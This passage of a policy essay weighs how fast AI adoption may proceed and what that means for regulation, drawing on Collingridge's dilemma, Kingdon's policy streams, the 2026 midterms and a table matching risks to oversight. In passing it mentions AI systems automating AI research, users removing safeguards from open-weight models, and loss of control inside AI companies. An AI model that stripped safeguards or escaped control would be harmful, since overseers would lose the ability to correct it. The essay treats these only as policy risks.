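Adoption that is slow today might speed up. If AI could do most AI research, each generation of models could help build the next one sooner. People who expect this also think that very capable systems could remove obstacles to their own adoption by learning how a company works and adapting to it. Decades of experience with electricity and computers would then be a poor guide to how fast AI will be adopted.

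Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI the most important indicator to watch. They suggest that planners reconsider any assumption of slow progress if that share passes 50%, or if AI can complete software projects that take several weeks. The second condition may be met soon. The research organization METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports a length of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach two 40-hour weeks around May 2027, although a system that fails half the time hasn't really mastered such projects.

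The first indicator is harder to check because the companies own the best data and have little reason to publish figures that might help competitors or invite regulation. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies agree on a common way to measure automation and share the results. They also think annual reviews would be too slow if progress became very fast.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says that the normal-technology view holds unless the trend breaks, for example if AI starts improving itself. But Narayanan doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously but see a widening gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

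That is a real limitation of the agents of 2026, but later agents may not share it. Better agents could take over much of the technical work of adoption, but they could not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years. So automated research would probably shorten the time before companies can use AI deeply more than the time before they are allowed to use it where mistakes are dangerous. The wait for permission does not protect against attackers or problems inside AI laboratories, where nobody needs permission to use AI.

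### Collingridge's dilemma

Extra time helps only if regulators know what to do with it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: when a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission in the early 1900s that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem cars caused. Tar solved that, but cities later grew up around the car, which is much harder to undo.

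*AI as Normal Technology* describes both halves of the dilemma. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too hard to identify AI's risks before deployment, and that early rules can lock in categories that soon stop making sense. For example, a law that calls all AI in insurance "high-risk" might treat a program that reads scanned forms like one that rejects claims. But they also acknowledge that adoption could be too fast for regulators to act in time. The EU has run into both problems. Its 2021 draft had no obvious place for general-purpose models, and its postponed rules will exempt many high-risk systems that reach the market before the new deadline.

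Chatbots are on the late side of the dilemma if we count users, but they are easier to change than most technologies that a billion people use. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone overnight, while a carmaker can't redesign the cars already on the road. Italy got an age check within weeks. People's habits will be harder to change. Lawmakers can fix specific faults in chatbots now, but they may not learn how years of use affect learning or friendship until people are very unwilling to give chatbots up.

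Workplace agents are still early in their adoption. Most companies haven't reorganized around them, so it would be fairly easy to require logs of what agents do or a way to reverse their actions. Detailed rules about which jobs agents may do would be guesses. High-stakes uses in medicine and lending are mostly at an early stage too, but experienced regulators already oversee those fields.

Open-weight models become hard to control as soon as they are released. AISI notes that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model. A government that wants to restrict such a model therefore has to act before its release, when nobody yet knows how people will use it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

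A November 20, 2026, report by the Republican chairs of two House committees describes Chinese AI models becoming entrenched in American companies. Companies are adopting these open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

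"Years" is plausible for a company that has retrained a model on its own data and built several products on it, but less so for one that rents a model through a standard interface and could switch suppliers fairly easily. The chairs have a political interest in the threat from China, so their warning needs independent evidence. Still, the case shows that a model can become entrenched without the public noticing. Someone who books a room or orders dinner has no reason to know which model the company uses, and a survey of chatbot users wouldn't detect this kind of use.

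Collingridge advised policymakers to avoid commitments that are hard to reverse and to keep watching for mistakes. For AI, that could mean requiring government contractors to show that they can switch models. Such a rule would be useful whichever risks turn out to be serious, so lawmakers could pass it before they know which ones are.

### Has a policy window opened?

A policy window is a period in which lawmakers can adopt a rule in time for it to shape how people use a technology. A window opens only through politics, though entrenchment can close it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three political "streams" that usually move separately. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials think they should do something about, often because of a crisis or a striking statistic. The proposal stream consists of solutions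 that specialists have worked out, sometimes years in advance. The politics stream includes the public mood, pressure from interest groups and changes in who holds office. Major laws tend to pass when the three come together, and the opportunity is usually brief.

The 1966 car safety law fits this well. Road deaths had been high for decades, and the federal government had already begun to set safety standards for the cars it bought. Ralph Nader's book drew attention to the problem, as did the news that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him. Democrats had a large majority in Congress after their landslide in 1964, though few voters had chosen a candidate that year because of car design.

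There is now plenty in the problem stream for AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, says that safety fears took over the policy debate in September 2026, after a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher. But by Sinha's count such fears have taken over the debate about once a year since 2023, and they evidently haven't been enough to get Congress to pass a law on the safety of advanced AI.

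Three major bills on advanced AI were also pending in December. Resilience has had less attention. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals and local governments to act on what they learn. Restricting an AI company may need only an order from the president, and it puts the burden on the business that created the risk. American policy may favor restrictions because they are easier to impose, even where better defenses would do more good.

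The politics stream changed most in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. The law firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

However, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI news publication Transformer, found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Members of Congress may conclude that voters won't punish them for doing nothing. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favor safety rules did well, so members may also be less afraid of the industry. The new majority can hold hearings and pass bills whatever voters had in mind,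 as the Congress of 1966 did.

Wide use combined with low trust probably didn't open this window. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed at about half since 2023, so it can't explain why the politics changed in 2026. But the combination may affect which laws pass. A rule that took chatbots away would anger many of the people who use them, while one that protects children or makes developers test their models takes nothing away from most users. The state laws on companion chatbots follow this pattern. Low confidence in the government is an obstacle, since voters who want regulation may still doubt any particular regulator.

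Transformer judges strong federal legislation to be much more likely from January 2027, but it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump signed the narrow Take It Down Act in 2025 and has criticized "overly burdensome" rules, so a law on children and chatbots seems more likely than a licensing system. If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a capability that first appears in closed models in January will be available to download by the summer. Even if Congress passes a law quickly, a new regulator will probably not have hired its staff by then.

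### Which delay matters for which risk

Whether slow adoption helps depends on what makes a harm grow. Some harms grow as more people use AI, and others as organizations rely on it for more of their work. Public reluctance to use AI protects people mainly where they can refuse it, as a passenger can refuse a driverless taxi, and much less where they have no choice or don't know that AI is involved. If a few users can cause the harm, slow adoption doesn't help, and the only time available is the adaptation buffer or whatever warning a developer gives.

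In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it and remedying the damage. Avoidance is most practical when a known company controls the system. Once anybody can download a model, society has to rely mostly on defense and remedy.

| Risk | Delay that governs it | Oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|
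| Chatbots that harm children or vulnerable adults | Breadth, and most of that time has passed | Duties on developers now, such as age protections, crisis procedures and independent audits |
| Job losses and worse working conditions | Depth | Frequent data on hours and tasks, with support for workers ready before it is needed |
| Errors in medicine, lending or hiring | Depth | Existing regulators, testing in real conditions and incident reports |
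| Decisions that people don't want AI to make | Acceptance, if people know and can refuse | Disclosure and a right to human review |
| Dependence on a supplier that may be unsafe | Depth, often out of public view | Purchasing rules and proof that a company can switch |
| Cyberattacks | None; a buffer of months | Early access for defenders, faster updates and recovery plans |
| Biological attacks | None; the buffer may already have begun | Screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring and stockpiles |
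| Accidents or loss of control inside AI companies | None | Reporting and inspection that cover internal use, before any release |
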